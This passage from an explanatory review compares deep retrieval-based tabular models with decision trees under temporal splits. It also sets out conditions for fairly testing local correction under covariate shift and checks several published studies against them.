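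TabR and ModernNCA beat strong decision-tree methods on earlier benchmarks, which mostly split rows into training and test sets at random. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this lead survives when the test rows come later than the training rows. It assembled eight datasets from industry, on subjects such as house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) repeated the comparison but divided the earlier rows differently. The table gives each method's average rank, where lower is better. The two studies compared different sets of methods, so only ranks in the same column are comparable.

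| Method | Rubachev and colleagues | Cai and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Network with special encoding of numbers | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Plain network | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 8.1 |

In the 2024 study, both retrieval models lost their lead and ranked below even a plain network. TabR did well only on weather data, where it had the second-lowest error. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that the retrieval models did worse because older rows may be less useful for predicting later ones, and because the datasets have many noisy or overlapping columns, which can distort distances. When they compared time-based and random splits of the same data, the ranking of methods changed on some datasets, so the columns can't be the whole explanation.

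Cai and Ye noticed that the original benchmark used the latest rows before the test period to choose a model's settings, so the retrieval models could not use the rows closest in time to the test. When Cai and Ye moved the training rows up to the test period and kept the other rows the same, ModernNCA improved by 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.6% for the three methods they tried. Their full procedure, which uses older rows to choose the settings, improved ModernNCA by 2.5%, TabR by 2.2% and the plain network by 3.5%. Recent data therefore helped in general, and the retrieval models did not gain unusually much. ModernNCA's ranking partly recovered, but decision trees stayed ahead.

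These results don't isolate covariate shift. Cai and Ye point out that the inputs, the labels and the relation between them can all change over time. For example, a new housing policy can change the price of an otherwise identical flat. Recent rows would help if the inputs had shifted, because they resemble the test rows, and also if the relation had changed, because their labels follow the current one. With some new labels, one could distinguish these cases by pairing new rows with very similar old ones. Under pure covariate shift, the labels within close pairs should differ only by noise. A consistent difference would suggest that the relation has changed or that a relevant column is missing.

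The image experiments have the opposite limitation. Blurring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, so the labelling rule stays nearly the same, but the source data may contain hardly any images similar to the strongly blurred ones.

### A fair test

A fair test of local correction under covariate shift would meet four conditions:

- **The same datastore for every method.** Otherwise a gain may come from extra data, as it mostly did in the translation experiments.
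- **Gains on shifted and unshifted inputs side by side.** In the running example with 100 stored points, residual correction lowers the mean squared error about seven times as much on the target as on the source, so most of the target gain is specific to the shifted region.
- **A baseline retrained on the same data.** A line refitted to the ten noisy points above 0.9 would have a mean squared error of about 0.008 on the target, compared with 0.0043 for residual correction. With 100 points in that interval, the refitted line's error would fall to about 0.0008, and it would beat a correction that uses ten neighbours.
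- **Results by distance to the neighbours.** A good average can hide harm to the inputs that are farthest from the datastore.

None of the five studies meets all four conditions. Zhang and colleagues gave AdaNPC and the ordinary network the same labelled source images, so the network had already trained on the images in the datastore. They also tested accuracy on the source after adaptation, but they did not compare AdaNPC's gains on new source images with its gains on the target, or break the results down by distance. In their main comparison, Jang and colleagues gave every method the same stream of test images but reported results only on shifted domains.

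T3AR had two million images that its competitors did not, so its comparison fails the first condition. Zancato and colleagues examined distance in a limited way. They made the pool more or less similar to the task data and found that accuracy fell as the difference grew. Cai and Ye varied the distance in time, which affected every model's training as well as the choice of neighbours.

The closest test is TabReD, in which Rubachev and colleagues trained every method on the same rows and compared time-based splits with random ones. They did not report results by distance. TabR's network also learns together with its retrieval step, so even this comparison doesn't show how much the same neighbours would improve a network that was already trained and frozen.
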